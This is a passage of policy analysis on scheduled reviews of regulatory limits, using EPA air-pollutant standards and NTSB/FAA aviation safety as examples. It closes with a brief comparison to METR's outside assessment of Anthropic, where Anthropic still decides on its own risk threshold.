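Air quality is the best example of a programme that worked. Since 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency has had to review its limits for six common pollutants every five years. Outside scientists check the agency's summary of the evidence before officials consider a new limit. The agency often missed its deadlines, and some reviews began only after lawsuits. But by 2010 it had completed reviews for all six pollutants and changed many of the limits, tightening some and relaxing others.

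The US Environmental Protection Agency had revised its standard for airborne particles three times. The original limit covered particles of all sizes. Research then showed that smaller particles did more harm, so the agency limited only particles below 10 micrometres across, and later added a limit for those below 2.5. The reviews therefore corrected what the agency measured as well as how much it allowed. Congress had funded a ten-year research programme timed to inform the reviews. McCray and colleagues argue that scheduled reviews encourage such research, because few people will pay to study a question that the government treats as closed.

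They do not give an overall rate at which reviews led to change. For transport safety, they cite more than 10,000 recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board, over 80% of which the authorities had carried out, but most of these concerned designs and practices. The FAA's figure for aircraft systems has not changed, which shows that a programme can be very good at learning from accidents without changing its acceptable level of risk.

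Regulators have some good reasons to dislike scheduled reviews. A rule that may soon change is harder to enforce, and agencies have little money to reopen old decisions. Companies want stable rules to plan around, and campaign groups may fear losing the argument the second time. In the three most prominent programmes, the pressure for review came from outside the agency, usually from Congress.

In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who decide whether to change the rule. For example, the Safety Board investigates a crash, and the FAA decides what to require of manufacturers. METR, an outside group, assessed Anthropic, but Anthropic itself decides whether to change its threshold.
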